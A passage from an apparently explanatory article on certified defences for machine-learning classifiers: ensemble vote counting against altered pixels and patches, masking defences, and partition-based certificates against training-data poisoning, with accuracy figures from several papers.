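A single network that saw every pixel was right on 95.4% of the images, so even with five blocks, the ensemble was about four percentage points less accurate. The best K in the table rises with the number of altered pixels, from 115 for 13 pixels to 250 for 26 and 500 for 52. With 25 members, the certificate can never cover 13 altered pixels, because they could change 13 votes, which is more than half.

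The median tolerance shows that the votes quickly become more divided as the ensemble grows. On the median image, the correct class led by about 16 votes out of 25, 22 out of 115, and 8 out of 250. The largest certificates also cover only slightly more images than a trivial classifier would. With 1,024 members, the ensemble certified 11.1% of the images against 130 altered pixels, while a classifier that always gives the same answer certifies 10% against any number.

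The arrangement of the blocks matters as well as their number. Neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so a member learns more from pixels spread evenly over the image. With 25 members, evenly spaced pixels gave a certified accuracy of 53.0% against 8 altered pixels, compared with 42.5% for randomly chosen ones. But when the number of members is a multiple of 32, the image's width in pixels, even spacing puts all of a member's pixels in one column. With 160 members, certified accuracy against 26 altered pixels was 27.8%, lower than with either 115 or 250.

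Replacing the simple voting rule with a run-off election recovers part of the loss. Under the simple rule, a member that votes for a third class adds nothing to the winner's lead. In a run-off, the first round selects the two most popular classes, and in the second every member votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. An attacker can change the result by winning the second round or by pushing the original winner out of the top two in the first, so the easier of these attacks sets the certified tolerance. With 115 members, the run-off raised the median tolerance from 11 pixels to 13 without retraining.

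The main alternative defense against this type of attack is randomized ablation, which takes a vote over a single network's predictions on up to 100,000 copies of the image, each showing only a few random pixels. Its best median tolerance was 10 pixels, with a clean accuracy of 64.7%. Hammoudeh and Lowd reached the same tolerance with 40 members and a clean accuracy of 75.0%. Certifying an image with 115 members took about 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomized ablation, but training took about ten times as long.

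Separate blocks also protect against features that an attacker alters during training, provided the labels are correct. If an attacker controls one sensor in a network, its readings may be wrong in every training example and at test time, but only one member uses them. In a test that used 128 features from weather records to predict the temperature to within 3°C, the median tolerance peaked at 4 features with 21 members. Clean accuracy at that size was 76.1%, compared with 92.7% for a single model.

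### Patches

A patch is a small connected area whose pixels the attacker can set freely, such as a sticker on a road sign. A 5 × 5 patch changes 25 pixels, which can affect 25 members when each member's pixels are spread over the whole image. Giving each member a compact block of pixels works better against patches, because a patch overlaps only a few blocks.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, used a single network in place of separate ensemble members. The network classifies the image from one vertical band at a time, with everything else blanked out, and votes once for each of the 32 positions where a band can start. Because the bands overlap, a patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 bands of width s. The patch cannot change the winning class if that class leads by more than 2(m + s − 1) votes.

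The table shows results for 5 × 5 patches on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Band width | Bands a patch touches | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 32 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 2 | 6 of 32 | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 8 of 32 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 6 | 10 of 32 | 87.9% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 12 of 32 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 of 32 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

Every row has the same number of votes, but the trade-off resembles the one for K. Wider bands make each vote more accurate but let the patch affect more votes.

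More votes do not help if the patch affects the same share of them. Levine and Feizi also tried square windows, which can start at any of the 1,024 pixels. A 5 × 5 patch touches 256 of the 12 × 12 windows, or a quarter of the votes, the same share as when it touches 8 of the 32 bands. The best certified accuracy with windows was 56.1%, slightly below that of the bands, and evaluation took about 28 times as long.

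A certificate designed for one shape can fail for another. When Hammoudeh and Lowd compared defences against all rectangles of 24 pixels, the band method's certified accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 0% depending on the rectangle's shape. A horizontal strip 24 pixels wide and one pixel high touches 27 of the 32 four-pixel-wide bands, which is too many for any lead to guarantee the prediction. Feature partition aggregation with 180 members certified 41.6% of the images against any 24 altered pixels, whether or not they formed a rectangle.

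Recent work extends the vote count in several ways. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct class stays among the k highest-ranked classes, which is easier than certifying that it stays first. *AGNNCert* (2025) classifies graphs, such as networks of linked documents, by dividing them into subgraphs that share no edges, so an altered edge changes only one subgraph and at most one vote.

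Other patch defences avoid voting on small pieces. PatchCleanser masks the image in many positions, so that at least one mask hides the patch completely, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Each prediction uses almost the whole image instead of a narrow band. *MRCert* (2026), which also uses masks, reports that a voting defence was about 10% less accurate on clean ImageNet photographs.

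A drawback of masking is that the network has to recognise partly covered objects. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images with two normally trained networks. Training these networks on masked images raised the rates to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 2.4 points. The patches covered 2.4% of the image, and each image required 666 passes through the network.

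### Small changes to every pixel

Vote counting protects against large changes confined to a few features or a small area, but it gives no guarantee against small changes to every pixel. An ℓ∞ budget of one brightness step lets the attacker alter every block, and the proof assumes that altering a block can change the vote of the member that sees it. All K votes could therefore change, however large K is.

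Levine and Feizi found their band method somewhat less accurate under such an attack than an undefended network. Gaussian smoothing can cover very small changes to every pixel, but at σ = 1 its sampling ceiling is an ℓ2 length of 3.8, and turning just 13 pixels from black to white is a change of length 6.2.

### Splitting the training data instead

The same count works if an attacker corrupts the training data (poisoning). Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided the training examples into K subsets and trained one member on each. An example's content determines its subset, so inserting or deleting an example affects only one member. Changing an image may move it to another subset, so it counts as a deletion and an insertion. In a table with one training example per row, this method divides the rows, while feature partition aggregation divides the columns.

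Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted training images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Ensembles can be certified against many more changes if the attacker can change only the labels, because every member can first learn from all the images without their labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a certified accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 against 392 changed labels, with 1,000 subsets of about 50 images each.

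The supply of training examples limits the number of members, K. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate model needs n clean examples, no learning method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If the conjecture is right, training about N/n members on n examples each comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

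On graph data, the subsets can become too small for the ensemble to stay accurate. Gosch and colleagues found that splitting a citation network with seven classes into 281 subsets left an average of only four labeled documents in each. Even with 80 larger subsets, accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for one network trained on all the labels. They therefore let each member add its own predicted labels to its subset before the final training. An altered label still affects only one member, because each member makes these predictions using only the labels in its own subset.

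Text generation needs a different guarantee, because one changed word affects all the words after it, and many such changes are harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) therefore certifies that poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output, instead of requiring the text to stay the same.

### When one model is better than the vote

Vote counting treats a single poisoned example as enough to change a member's vote, but it may take many more to change the vote of a member trained on thousands of examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, published in April 2026, calculates how many labels must be changed to make each member predict each class, then finds the fewest label changes that would change the ensemble's answer.

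With this information, fewer members can give a larger guarantee. In one CIFAR-10 setting, an ensemble of 10 members tolerated a median of 219 changed labels, while an ensemble of 1,000 tolerated 173. On MNIST, the figures were 356 with 12 members and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only correctly classified images. Both settings used strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits individual labels. With weak regularisation, adding members increased the tolerance.

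In several comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than its partitioned ensemble. For telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, the single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the number of changed labels where the best ensemble's fell to zero. On CIFAR-10, a single model certified some images against up to 1,000 changed labels, while a plain vote count with 1,000 members can certify against at most 500.

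The reason is easiest to see in the simplest model tested. It predicts by a weighted vote of all the training labels, and each label's weight depends on how similar its image is to the test image. Suppose 909 labels have equal weight and all support the correct class. An attacker has to change 455 of them to reverse the result. If nine members each hold 101 of the labels, the attacker needs only 51 changes in each of five members, or 255 in total. A certificate based only on the members' votes guarantees the result against just 4 label changes.

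The calculation is exact for infinitely wide networks and only approximate for real ones. It concerns altered training labels, not altered inputs. Changing one training label changes one term in the weighted vote but not that term's weight. Changing one pixel of the test image can change the image's similarity to every training image, and therefore every weight. The comparison thus does not show that a single network that sees the whole image could be certified against more altered pixels than an ensemble whose members each see one block.
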